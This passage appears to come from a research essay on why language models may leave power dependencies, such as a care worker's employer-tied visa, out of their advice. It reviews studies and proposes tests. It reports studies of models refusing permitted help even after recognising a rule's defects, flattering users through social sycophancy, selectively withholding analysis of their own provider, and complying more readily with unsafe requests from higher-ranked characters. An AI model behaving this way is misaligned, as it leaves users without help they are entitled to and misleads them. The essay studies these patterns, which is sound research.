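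The models are again compared with what people say, in this case raters' predictions, since nobody observed what bystanders actually did. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If these raters did too, real bystanders are milder than they predicted, and the models are further from the truth than they appear. The raters were also judging American life, some stories had only three raters, and the raters agreed only moderately.

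For the care worker, the largest gap in NormReact is that it varies how close people are but not how much power one has over the other. Its scale runs from sister to stranger, which leaves no place for an employer who owns the house and sponsors the visa. We therefore can't infer from these results that a model would overestimate what her employer might do to her. It might predict plenty of gossip from the neighbours and still miss that her employer could end the visa sponsorship, the one sanction that could force her out of the country.

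Rai and colleagues did not test base models either, and they leave open whether the punitive tendency comes from pretraining or from tuning. They suggest that online text contains more outrage than forbearance, and that tuning may reward decisive verdicts. Van Nuenen, by contrast, suspects that tuning makes models less decisive. Both could be right if tuning affects advice and prediction differently.

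### Advice, prediction and explanation

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Van Nuenen asked models an open question and counted the ways they phrased their advice. Rai and colleagues asked a cued question, giving models a list of possible sanctions and counting the ones they predicted. The studies also used different models, different kinds of problems and different human comparison groups. A model could easily tell a woman to talk it over with her husband and then, when asked how her family would react to a divorce, predict strong disapproval.

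The finding that "models omit power" is therefore too coarse to explain. An experimenter has to ask the same model at least three questions about the same scenario. "What should I do?" calls for advice, and an answer may rightly stop short of an instruction as long as it includes the facts. "What will happen if I refuse?" calls for a prediction, which can err by missing a likely sanction or inventing one. "Why do I keep agreeing?" calls for an explanation. The dependency is most of that explanation, so caution about telling people what to do doesn't justify leaving it out.

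Neither study measured how models explain a situation. The nearest evidence is van Nuenen's count of terms like "gaslighting", which is weak because a model can use the word without saying who depends on whom. We therefore still lack a proper measurement of answers to the care worker's question, which best fits the idea of an omission. That would require the coding scheme above, minimal pairs that change only her visa, and answers both from people who know such households and from people who don't. Researchers should also test the three explanations separately on each kind of question, since tuning might account for cautious advice while the training text might account for exaggerated punishment.

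## Asking for the missing content directly

When a model's answer to the care worker leaves out her visa, the easiest next step is to ask the model about it. If the reply then includes the risk of her losing her job, her room and her right to stay by refusing, the model had learned enough to include this in its first answer, and something other than inability kept it out.

### One scenario in three forms

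The experimenter keeps the scenario fixed and changes only the question that follows it. The open question is the care worker's own, "Why do I keep agreeing?", and the cued one might be "What happens to her if she refuses?" The experimenter can also give the model a role, such as immigration solicitor, or ask it to write a story, such as the scene in which the care worker tells her employer that she is going out that evening.

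Asking for a story removes one reason for caution, because an unfair accusation can't harm an invented employer. The model also has to write what the employer does next. If he starts talking about sponsorship paperwork, the model may have connected the visa to the evenings, or it may have copied one of the many cruel employers in fiction, so a story needs the same checks as an answer. Giving the model a role can change the tone of an answer without improving its analysis, as when van Nuenen's models became more direct in the role of forum members.

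Cues differ in how much of the answer they reveal. "How free is she to refuse?" reveals little. "What happens to her if she refuses?" implies that something does happen, and "Is he using her visa to control her?" contains the answer. It makes sense to start with the weakest cue and work up, using a new conversation each time so that earlier cues aren't in the model's context.

If a model answers well when asked directly for the missing content, it can represent at least some of that content, though a limit of the architecture could still make it fail on complicated cases. A bad answer proves much less, because the cause may not be the architecture. The model may have misread the question or run out of room, its developers may have tuned it to avoid the subject, or the experimenter may have drawn an unlucky sample.

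### Whether the model can tell the cases apart

A model that reported coercion in every household would also give the right answer about the care worker. Minimal pairs can detect such a model. In one version of her story, her visa ties her to her employer, and in the other it lets her change employers freely. In both versions, he owns her room and pays her wages, the word "visa" appears, and the story ends with the same cue. The coder checks only whether the answer says that her right to stay depends on him, which is true only in the first version.

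The measure for this comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone distinguishes two things from how readily they say yes. The hit rate is the share of cases with the dependency in which the model names it. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the dependency in which the model names it anyway. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two:

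d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the model can't tell the cases apart. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model and question | Names the dependency where it exists | Names it where it does not | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cued | 95% | 10% | 2.9 |
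| Model B, cued | 95% | 90% | 0.4 |
| Model A, open | 50% | 0.2% | 2.9 |

Models A and B would score the same in a test that used only scenarios with a tied visa. Model B has learned to discuss dependency when asked questions of this kind, and it hardly uses the visa rule.

Model A mentions the dependency about half as often on the open question as on the cued question, but its d′ is the same. It distinguishes tied visas from free ones equally well on both questions, but needs more prompting to bring up the dependency. The standard form of the tuning explanation predicts this result. The limit explanation predicts a low d′ however the experimenter asks.

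The last row of the table would be hard to establish. If the false-alarm rate were 1% rather than 0.2%, d′ would fall to 2.3, and it takes at least several hundred answers to tell those two rates apart. A rate of zero makes d′ infinite, so researchers usually add a small correction to the counts. The formula also assumes that the model's evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both kinds of case, which nobody has checked for language models and visas.

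The test is harder in a third version of the story, where the visa ties her to her employer but another licensed sponsor has offered her a job. A model that reacts only to the phrase "ties her" will give the same answer as before, but one that applies Emerson's point about alternatives should answer that she depends on him less.

### Content that appears only on request

No published study has run exactly this test on dependency. The clearest comparison of open and cued questions, Shigemura's *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), is about miracles. It looked for solutions with no ordinary cause, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. The study used ten everyday scenarios, including a quarrel, a shortage and a lack of time, and presented each one once as a request for a story and once as a request for advice. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered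 every prompt five times, giving 300 answers.

None of the 300 contained such a solution, so the true rate is probably below about 1.2%. In 90 separate trials, Shigemura asked the models outright for examples of problems solved by supernatural means or coincidence. They supplied some in 80% to 87% of the trials, depending on the model.

So a model can have detailed knowledge of a kind of content and still hardly ever produce it in ordinary use. Its failure to mention the visa is therefore poor evidence that it lacks knowledge of visas. But the cue in this study was a request for a list. Listing miracles on request, like defining coercion on request, doesn't show that a model would recognize a case when one comes up.

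The study also lacks human answers to the same prompts. People giving advice about a missed deadline don't usually recommend a miracle either, so finding none in 150 pieces of advice is unremarkable. Finding none in 150 stories is more surprising, but Shigemura was the only person who classified the answers, and counted doubtful cases as ordinary causes. The paper describes the pattern as consistent with the effects of tuning, but it didn't test a base model, which might also have avoided miracles when continuing the same prompts.

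All this applies to power only by analogy. Miracles are rarely relevant to a problem about a deadline, so a model that leaves them out has made no mistake. The care worker's visa, however, is part of her story and explains much of what she is asking about.

### Requests that shift power

What a model agrees to do can also show that it has registered a power relation. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese, with 576 short requests for help with changing who holds power. In some, the user would gain power without taking it from anyone. In others, someone else would lose power and the user would gain none. In the rest, which the researchers call power grabbing, the user would take power from someone else. None of the requests named a method, so a refusal could not be a reaction to illegal or violent means. Another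 192 requests did not involve a shift in power but were of kinds that models tend to refuse, such as dark fiction.

On average, the models refused 3.1% of the requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those to reduce someone else's power and 23.6% of the power grabs. All 24 models followed this order, although their overall refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%. The rate for power grabs is 6 percentage points higher than the other two combined, so the models seem to react to the transfer of power from one party to another as well as to the gain and the loss.

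The models also refused power grabs more often when more people would lose, with refusal rising from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The researchers detected no such rise for requests that shifted no power. This is hard to reconcile with a strong limit explanation, because a model that could not represent who gains from whom would have to produce the same ordering by reacting to words that happen to go with each type of request. That is still possible, because the types describe different situations and are not minimal pairs.

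Elsewhere, Martorell and colleagues compared nearly identical requests. Rewriting a request so that the user was an AI agent roughly doubled the odds of refusal for requests that shifted power, and raised them by less than half for the others. Swapping the nationalities of user and target across the US-China divide changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

For the care worker, the most important result is that the user's standing only weakly affected whether the models refused. Each request came from a newcomer, an established person or someone already dominant. Within any single type of request, the user's standing made no detectable difference to refusal. Across all three types combined, the odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step up in standing. The models responded much more clearly to how many people would lose power. An assistant that gives so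 little weight to the user's standing might help the employer about as readily as it helps the care worker.

Whether a model helps her might also depend on how she words the request. Emerson treats power as a relation, so finding another sponsor automatically reduces her employer's power over her. "Help me find another sponsor" sounds like gaining power at nobody's expense, while "help me end his say over my evenings" sounds like taking it from him, though the practical step could be the same. An experimenter could give a model both requests, with the situation unchanged, and see whether its response depends on the relation or the wording.

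*PowerBench* measures only whether a model helps. An answer that helps the employer write a tighter rota counts as help whether or not it mentions what the carer could lose. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, sent each request once and used one automated judge, which agreed with the majority of human markers on 88% of 60 sampled answers. A preliminary test of eight models suggests that they refuse less often with reasoning switched on.

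### Rules that do not deserve obedience

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) recorded both what models did and what they discussed. A model generated 1,290 messages in which a user wants help getting round a rule set by anyone from a national government to a landlord. The rule is fair in a control group of messages, while in the rest the people who made it had no standing to do so, its content is indefensible, someone applies it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception.

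Across 18 model configurations from seven families, the models helped in 24.6% of the cases with an undermined rule and 4.2% of those with a fair one. They discussed whether the rule still deserved obedience in 57.5% of the cases with an undermined rule and 4.5% of those with a fair one. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.0 for helping and 1.9 for discussing, so the models' discussion separated undermined rules from fair ones much better than their decisions to help did.

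More than half of the refusals (56.5%) discussed the case against the rule. The published rates imply that about 61% of the helpful answers did too, so whether a model discussed that case barely predicts whether it helped. This makes "blind" an odd word for the refusals. Pattison and colleagues themselves conclude that the models often recognise a rule's defects and still decline to help.

The 1.9 figure is probably too high, because a fair rule gives a model little to discuss. The automated judge also credited models with such discussion more often than two human reviewers did. The reviewers and the judge agreed closely on whether an answer helped, so the low rate of help is more reliable.

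Grok-4's results show why the control cases matter. Grok-4 helped with 58% of the undermined rules, more than any other model, and on that figure alone it would look the most responsive to injustice. But it also helped with 33.5% of the fair rules. Its d′ for helping is about 0.6, lower than the pooled figure, and Pattison and colleagues rightly call it more permissive rather than more discriminating.

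The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it didn't give usable help with breaking the rule, even if it offered sympathy or pointed to legal channels. A refusal can therefore still be decent advice. Suppose the care worker asks how to work weekends for a second family without the authorities noticing. A model might say that the visa rule leaves her at one man's mercy, warn her that breaking it could get her deported and suggest an immigration adviser. That answer counts as a refusal even though it describes both her dependence and the risk of deportation. However, risk to the user doesn't explain all the refusals. Where a separate check found that helping required no dangerous knowledge, the models still refused 59.6% of requests about undermined rules.

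The user messages in *Blind Refusal* gave the models a good deal of help in noticing what they might otherwise have left out. Among other checks, the paper required that a careful reader could tell from each message alone what was wrong with the rule. Responding to an injustice that a user has laid out is easier than noticing a dependency in a story about something else.

### Stories and roles

The largest body of evidence on stories comes from older models. For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2025), a short account by the same group, dates the collection to between August and November 2023. The researchers call the models "base models", but ChatGPT and Claude were tuned assistants, so the stories can't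 show what tuning changed.

Each of 50 scenarios had a power-neutral prompt and a power-laden one. For example, the power-neutral prompt might be for a story about an American student who excels in science, and the power-laden prompt for a story about an American star student who mentors a struggling one. Other pairs involved doctors and patients, or couples in which one partner pays the bill. No prompt mentioned race or gender.

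The models assigned names to the roles very unevenly. In the school stories, the name Maria appeared 550 times in the power-neutral version, 364 times as the star student and 13,580 times as the struggling one. The counts for Sarah, in the same order, were 11,699, 10,925 and 5,939. When a prompt contained a hierarchy, the models strongly associated certain names with the lower position, which is a form of knowledge about power, though a stereotyped one.

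Their stories rarely explained the hierarchy. In one, a social worker called Sara finds food and arranges a payment plan for Jamal, an unemployed father, who marvels at her persistence. The reader learns that he lost his job, but not how or why. Shieh and colleagues conclude that such stories attribute the characters' difficulties to foreignness or personality and leave out the larger structures behind them. The advice to the care worker to set clear boundaries similarly treats her position as a matter of character.

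In the same stories, the disparity by nationality was even larger. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, counted 8,919 foreign characters in subordinate roles and 145 in dominant ones, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Much of this disparity comes from the prompts, which described the star student or the doctor as American and left only the other person's nationality open, so foreign characters had few chances to appear in dominant roles. The same wording may also have made names like Maria more common in subordinate roles.

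Nguyen and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 Nano for 292,500 stories, each with a dominant character from one of 195 countries. Only 172 stories introduced a character from another country, always in the subordinate role. Prompts about the United States produced 21 of these, the most of any country, followed by prompts about the Netherlands with 6. The counts are small, but something specific to American settings seems to remain after the change of wording.

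One story from the 2023 set, written by PaLM 2, resembles the care worker's situation. An American tells his wife, a Chinese immigrant, to take out the rubbish and wash up. She objects, he replies that men don't do chores, and she gives in. The story never mentions what she might lose by refusing. An experimenter could ask the model why she gave in, then change her immigration status in the story and ask again.

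Newer models still produce stereotypes in open-ended writing. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages and found harmful associations that varied with the language of the prompt and fell on groups that are prominent targets locally. Yet leading models get close to full marks on tests that ask them to recognise bias, and Claude Opus scored 99.7% on BBQ, a standard test of this kind. The stereotypes that appear in open writing disappear under direct questioning. Content that a model wrongly omits from open writing may appear when the model is asked about it directly. In both cases, a high score on questions that cue the content is little evidence of what a model writes without the cue.

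Asking a model to speak as somebody else may not bring out everything it leaves out of advice, because models in one study played self-serving and malicious characters less faithfully than good ones. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 model configurations on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model scored how well each performance fitted the character, starting from 5 and deducting points for lapses. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who are self-serving but not malicious.

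In a scene where two scheming rulers try to outmaneuver each other, Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threaten violence, while GLM-4.6, an open model from China, wrote a wary exchange of smiles and hints. So when models write coercion in fiction, they may have more trouble with unspoken leverage than with explicit threats. The care worker's employer, if he threatens her at all, would do it with a remark about paperwork. A model that can only write him as a bully might also fail to recognize a threat he makes politely.

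Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which penalises deceit and manipulation, but their figures fit this explanation only loosely. At every moral level where both traits appeared, "loyal" characters received larger penalties than "manipulative" ones, and no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Grok-4 was the most permissive model in *Blind Refusal*, yet it scored 2.54 on villains, marginally below Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.56. Another possible explanation is that subtle characters are harder to write. The study doesn't include a comparison with base models or human writers, which could settle the question.

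### Inferring a limit from a refusal

Some people who ask directly and get a refusal conclude that the model is built to refuse. *Artificial Barriers to Intelligence*, a November 2025 article in the online magazine Quillette, draws this conclusion from nine trials. Its author asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 two neutral questions and ten contentious ones on topics such as immigration, quotas and the results of colonial rule. Whenever an answer was evasive, the author acknowledged that the topic might be complex and asked for a direct answer.

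The models always answered the neutral questions directly. They evaded between 31% and 78% of the questions about immigration, institutions and demographic patterns, and between 39% and 80% of the evasive answers became direct after the follow-up. The follow-up contained no new information, so the author reasonably infers that the models could have answered directly the first time. The direct answers were not necessarily better, because a model that yields to pressure will also drop warranted hedges.

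In all nine trials, Claude hedged on the colonialism question and then refused outright when pressed. The article takes this as proof of a "hard architectural limit", but the trials covered only one question, and nine are too few to show that Claude never answers it. A model that answered directly 28% of the time would still fail every trial in about one in twenty sets of nine. Even if Claude refused that wording every time, it might answer a question about tax collection in a particular colony, or one framed as a history exam essay.

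Tuning, a system prompt or a filter can make a model respond the same way every time, so even perfect consistency would not point to architecture. The causes the article goes on to give are human raters, safety guidelines and the choice of training text, none of which is part of the architecture. "Architectural" seems to mean little more than "built in" here. The distinction matters because tuned behavior can be changed with different tuning, while a limit of the architecture would require a different kind of model.

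The article also cites an admission by GPT-5 as evidence. GPT-5 reviewed the author's research, and the author told it that the review had shown the same evasions the research described. The model agreed and said that avoidance was "baked into alignment". The accusation was another leading cue, and a model that admits to evasion whenever someone accuses it would have said the same. The article does not include the other half of the minimal pair, which is an equally firm accusation about a review that evaded nothing.

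An experimenter could attribute the refusal to the architecture only if it persisted after they changed everything else. This test is partly possible with an open model, because the base version has the same architecture and none of the tuning. If the base version can discuss colonial rule or the care worker's visa, the architecture isn't what prevents the assistant from discussing them.

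## Comparing the model before and after tuning

If a base model explains the care worker's dependence on her employer and the assistant made from it does not, tuning probably caused the omission. The reason could be that raters prefer answers that sound familiar or agreeable, that developers penalise accusations and firm instructions as harmful, or that a written policy calls for even-handedness. Each of these would change answers differently, so a well-designed comparison can also give some idea of which one is responsible.

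### Raters who prefer familiar answers

People tend to like text that they find easy to predict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this preference, which they call typicality bias, also affects the ratings that developers use in preference training. They model the score of an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well the answer does its job, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise. This probability roughly measures how typical the answer is. If α is above zero, a rater choosing between two equally good answers will tend to favour the more typical one.

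Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from the base version of GLM 4.5. Some of this effect may come from clarity rather than bias, because the clearer of two equally correct answers may also be more predictable.

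Preference training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty with weight β keeps it close to the base model. The best compromise is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The exponential factor is the same for equally good answers, so training in effect raises each one's base probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since γ is greater than 1, this shifts probability from rarer answers to more common ones.

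An invented example shows how this could lead the model to leave out the visa. Suppose the base model has 25 equally good answers to the care worker. Five are stock versions of the advice to set boundaries, each with a probability of 10%. The other 20 explain her dependence on the visa in different ways, each with a probability of 2.5%. The base model therefore mentions the visa half the time. If α equals β, γ is 2 and training squares the probabilities. The boundaries answers now have a total weight of 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 and the visa answers 20 × 0.025² = 0.0125, so the share that mentions the visa falls from 50% to 20%. This happens even though no rater objected to the visa. There are more ways to describe one person's circumstances than to advise setting boundaries, so each visa answer starts with a lower probability and squaring reduces it by a larger factor.

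Typicality bias would amplify whatever the base model already tends to write. Answers about a kidnapping nearly always mention the threat, so tuning would make the model even less likely to leave it out. The data explanation and the tuning explanation can therefore both be true: the training text determines which answer is typical, and tuning makes that answer almost universal.

The formula also suggests a control, which is to run the base model at a low temperature. Temperature governs how readily a model picks less likely tokens, and halving it squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. If the base model then omits the visa about as often as the tuned model does, tuning may have done little more than make the base model's likely answers more likely. Lowering the temperature only approximates the formula, because temperature acts on one token at a time and the formula applies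 to whole answers.

Sharpening seems to leave much of the variety recoverable. Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and report that this recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The result fits better with Sornette and colleagues' view that tuning leaves learned patterns in place than with Pock and colleagues' view that tuning removes them, but the recovered variety was in creative writing. An experimenter could ask a tuned model for five explanations of why the care worker keeps agreeing, and check whether any of them mention the visa. The request is itself a weak cue, because it makes the model go beyond its first idea.

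Some models don't show the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that, depending on the model and the dataset, answers can be more varied than the human ones they should resemble. The amount of sharpening is therefore worth measuring for each model.

### Raters who prefer agreeable answers

Raters may also reward answers that make the user feel good. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the positive image people want to keep of themselves. Its test, ELEPHANT, compared eight tuned models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The table gives the share of answers that showed each behaviour.

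| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language, such as hedged suggestions | 87% | 20% |
| Indirect action, meaning advice on coping or thinking that leaves the situation as it was | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

The last two behaviours come close to omission as defined here. Indirect action covers much of what Emerson called cost reduction, such as learning to mind the evenings less. The care worker also frames her agreement as a fact about herself when she asks "why do I keep agreeing?" An answer about her fear of disappointing people accepts that framing, while an answer about the visa changes it.

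Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same behaviours in three public sets of preference data, using 1,404 requests for personal advice. The answers raters preferred had significantly more emotional validation and indirect language than those they rejected. The researchers found no difference in indirect action or framing. This weakens the case that raters taught models to leave out power, because it supports the idea that they rewarded a soothing tone but not that they rewarded the omission itself.

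It doesn't rule out such a reward either. When both answers in a pair accept the user's framing, raters' choices between them don't show whether they prefer answers that accept it. If the answers in those datasets accepted it 90% of the time, independently of each other, only 18% of the pairs, or about 250, would include one answer that accepts the framing and one that challenges it. A better test would show raters pairs of answers to the care worker that are equally warm and long, but only one of which mentions the visa.

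A sycophantic model should also agree with the care worker if she writes "he is using my visa to control me", even though she might be wrong. An experimenter can test this by keeping the facts fixed and changing only how she describes them. If the model mentions the dependency when she resents it and omits it when she blames herself, sycophancy is a good explanation. If the model omits it in both cases, that would suggest a different cause.

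When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to challenge users' framing, its scores improved, but its challenges tended to be superficial, unlike the useful ones that people made. If tuning alone explained the behaviour, the instruction should have worked better, because the model would already have been able to make useful challenges when told to. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a later version of ELEPHANT with four dimensions: validation, indirectness, framing and moral judgement. It does not list indirect action among them, so the 2025 version is more useful for studying omissions.

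### Harm rules and written policies

Harm rules could more directly stop a model from mentioning the visa. Suppose a developer's guidelines penalise answers that accuse someone based on only one person's account. They would rule out "he is using your visa to control you" but allow "your visa depends on this job". However, raters usually score whole answers, and many answers that say the visa depends on the job also make the accusation. Training against the accusation may therefore also make the model mention the visa less often.

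A scenario with nobody to accuse would help isolate this mechanism. In one version, the employer is kind and has offered to help her move to another family, but has just learned that the visa rules don't allow it. She depends on him as much as she would on a demanding employer. If the tuned model explains the visa in this version but not when the employer is demanding, it has probably learned to avoid accusations. If it omits the visa in both, typicality bias is more likely.

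There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes an 86-turn conversation in which a model readily analysed other companies but repeatedly said that it could not evaluate its own provider. Lee calls this selective withholding "learned incapacity" and makes no claim about its cause. A single conversation shows that the pattern can occur, but a system prompt could produce it as easily as training.

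Developers also publish some of the behaviour they want from their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the February 2025 version. One tells the model to assume an objective point of view. Another tells it to provide information without giving regulated advice, which presumably includes legal advice.

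A model could learn the wrong lesson from the first of these. It might give the carer and her employer a sentence each, write that both have needs, and so describe an unequal relationship as if it were equal. By Emerson's account, an objective description would include who depends on whom and how much. The rule about regulated advice favours mentioning the visa, because it requires information and restricts only advice. Under another heading, no topic is off limits, apart from certain exceptions. These rules as written don't require OpenAI's models to omit the visa, but if the models do omit it, training meant to enforce the rules could have gone too far.

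When OpenAI announced that version, it said that developers and users can override most of the guidelines. An experimenter can therefore add an instruction to the prompt to state any dependency between the people involved. If the model then does so, the omission is a default that users could change. But the policy's text is weak evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI describes the Spec as a "north star" and runs separate tests of how well its models follow it.

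### The same scenarios at every stage

The main test is to give the same scenarios to the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after preference training and the final model. This requires a model family whose developer publishes every stage, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their leading assistants, so outsiders can't run the test on the models that most people use.

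A base model continues documents, so it may respond to the care worker's message by writing the message's next paragraph. The experimenter therefore has to supply a document in which an answer comes next, such as a page with a reader's letter followed by the heading "Reply". The model should get exactly the same page at every stage. A second run can put the question to each tuned version in its own chat format, to measure how much the page affects the answers.

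How often a base model omits power depends heavily on the kind of page it is continuing. Replies will probably discuss feelings in a magazine's advice column and start with the visa on an immigration forum. The experimenter should use several kinds of page and report each separately, because an average over magazines and legal forums mostly depends on how many of each were included. One or two sample letters with replies help a base model keep to the format. They should be about something unrelated, such as a leaking roof, so that they don't influence what it writes about power.

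Other conditions need to stay the same too:

- **Length.** Tuned models often write more, and a longer answer has more chances to mention the visa. An equal limit, long enough for a full explanation, keeps this from hiding an effect.
- **Failed answers.** Base models sometimes wander off or start another letter. The experimenter should report results with and without these answers, since leaving them out can make the base model look better.
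- **The user.** MIT News reports research in which models misinformed some users or refused to answer them, so her nationality and education should appear in the same words every time.
- **Access.** The final model can behave differently in a chat product and through a programming interface, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found. One route has to serve for the whole comparison.

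Asking about many scenarios is also better than asking about one scenario many times. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. A hundred nearly identical answers to the care worker provide little more information than one, so asking about a hundred different households is much more informative.

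Even a base model's rate of omission may reflect the habits of older assistants, because recent training text contains a lot of writing by chatbots and some developers add example conversations before they call a model "base". An older base model, trained before such text was common, is a useful extra comparison, although it will probably be less capable overall.

### What the results would mean

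The figures in this table are invented. They give the share of answers that mention the dependency in scenarios that contain it.

| Model | Open question | Cued question |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 90% |
| Tuned | 20% | 90% |

Both versions can describe the dependency when asked, but the tuned version mentions it unprompted much less often, which suggests that tuning causes the omission. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference would be between about 17 and 43 percentage points with 100 scenarios for each version, but could be as small as 2 points with 20.

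If the base model also mentions the dependency in only 20% of its open answers, and both versions still score 90% on cued questions, tuning has made no difference that this test can measure. The likely causes are the format of the question and the training text, in which replies to letters like this may seldom mention the dependency. Putting the question on a different kind of page helps to separate these causes. If the base model reaches 60% on a page from a legal forum, its training text contained enough about sponsored visas, but it also learned that advice columns don't discuss them. If it stays at 20% on every page, the simpler form of the data explanation becomes more plausible, because descriptions of this kind of dependency may be rare everywhere.

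A fall from 50% to 20% could also be an improvement. Suppose the base model wrongly reports the dependency in 16% of the matching scenarios where her visa lets her change employers, and the tuned model does so in 3%. Sensitivity (d′) is then about 1.0 for both, so tuning has made the model more reluctant to mention dependency but no worse at telling the cases apart. If the tuned model's false-alarm rate stays at 16% instead, d′ drops to about 0.15, and its open answers hardly depend on the visa rule.

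Testing the model after each training stage shows where to intervene. If the share falls from 50% to 25% after supervised fine-tuning and to 20% after preference training, the developer should look first at the example answers used in fine-tuning. The preference rankings may still be a cause, because preference training started from a share of only 25% and might have had the larger effect if it had come first. The example answers can also pass on the effects of another model's preference training, since developers often take them from an assistant that has already had it.

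If the tuned model also did badly on cued questions, the experimenter would have to look at its internal activations to tell whether tuning had removed the information or only made the model avoid using it.

### Rank in simulated conversations

Researchers have suspected for several years that tuning affects how models handle conflict. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues put 25 characters run by a language model in a simulated town, and remarked that tuning seemed to have made the characters too cooperative. They had no untuned version of the model for comparison.

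Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, did compare training stages, in conversations between speakers of unequal rank. They used 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, bishop and priest, and head chef and sous chef, and gave each speaker a short personal description. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs that they checked. Six tuned models then acted out conversations of up to 15 turns. The researchers looked for four effects known from studies of people:

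- Higher-ranking speakers say "we" more and "I" less.
- Speakers, especially lower-ranking ones, match their partner's style.
- People find the same argument more persuasive from someone of higher rank.
- People are more likely to carry out a harmful request from a superior.

The table gives results for three of the effects, with the figure for the lower rank first in each cell. Pronoun figures are percentages of the words spoken. For persuasion and compliance, rank refers to the speaker who argues or makes the request.

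| Model | "I" words | "We" words | Persuasion succeeds | Partner complies with unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 / 2.02 | 3.91 / 4.07 | 20.5% / 26.6% | 7.0% / 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 25.0% / 30.9% | 8.1% / 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.35 / 0.36 | 1.30 / 1.34 | 18.3% / 24.7% | 6.4% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48 / 2.39 | 4.13 / 4.30 | 16.9% / 18.5% | 5.8% / 7.9% |
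| GPT-4.1 | 2.32 / 1.66 | 2.94 / 3.66 | 19.5% / 23.2% | 6.1% / 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.15 / 0.77 | 3.15 / 3.71 | 15.7% / 18.2% | 5.2% / 7.4% |

The pronoun effect is clear in the two GPT models, slight in the Llama models and absent in the other two. Persuasion and compliance rise with rank in every model, usually by a few points. Even when a superior asked, every model's character refused at least 88% of the unsafe requests, so Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* overstates the result when it reports that the agents "seem to obey authority".

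Rank had no reliable effect on style matching. The researchers took eight kinds of word, such as articles and prepositions, and counted how many a speaker used at a rate closer to the partner's usual rate than to the speaker's own. The four open models matched on six or seven of the eight at both ranks, and the differences between ranks were not statistically significant. The GPT models matched on about four, roughly what chance would give.

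Vijjini and colleagues also tried to control the effects by defining each one in the prompt and asking for a high degree of it, a low degree or none. When asked for no authority bias, GPT-5's characters resisted nearly everybody, giving in to 1.6% of arguments from lower-ranked characters and 1.8% of those from higher-ranked ones. Higher rank still made persuasion about 13% more likely to succeed, compared with about 16% before the instruction, although the researchers take the results as a sign that GPT-5 is easy to control. With Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates fell to 15.8% and 20.7%, but the relative advantage of higher rank stayed at about 30%. The prompt seems to have changed how readily the characters yielded more than how much rank counted.

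All of this counts against the strongest limit explanation, since models that could not detect rank at all would not respond to it. But rank is different from power as Dahl and Emerson define it. A bishop may persuade a priest by sounding more knowledgeable, and these role pairs don't specify whether the priest could go elsewhere. To test for dependency, an experimenter could keep the manager and the argument the same and vary only whether the employee has another job offer.

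### Whether the effects come from pretraining

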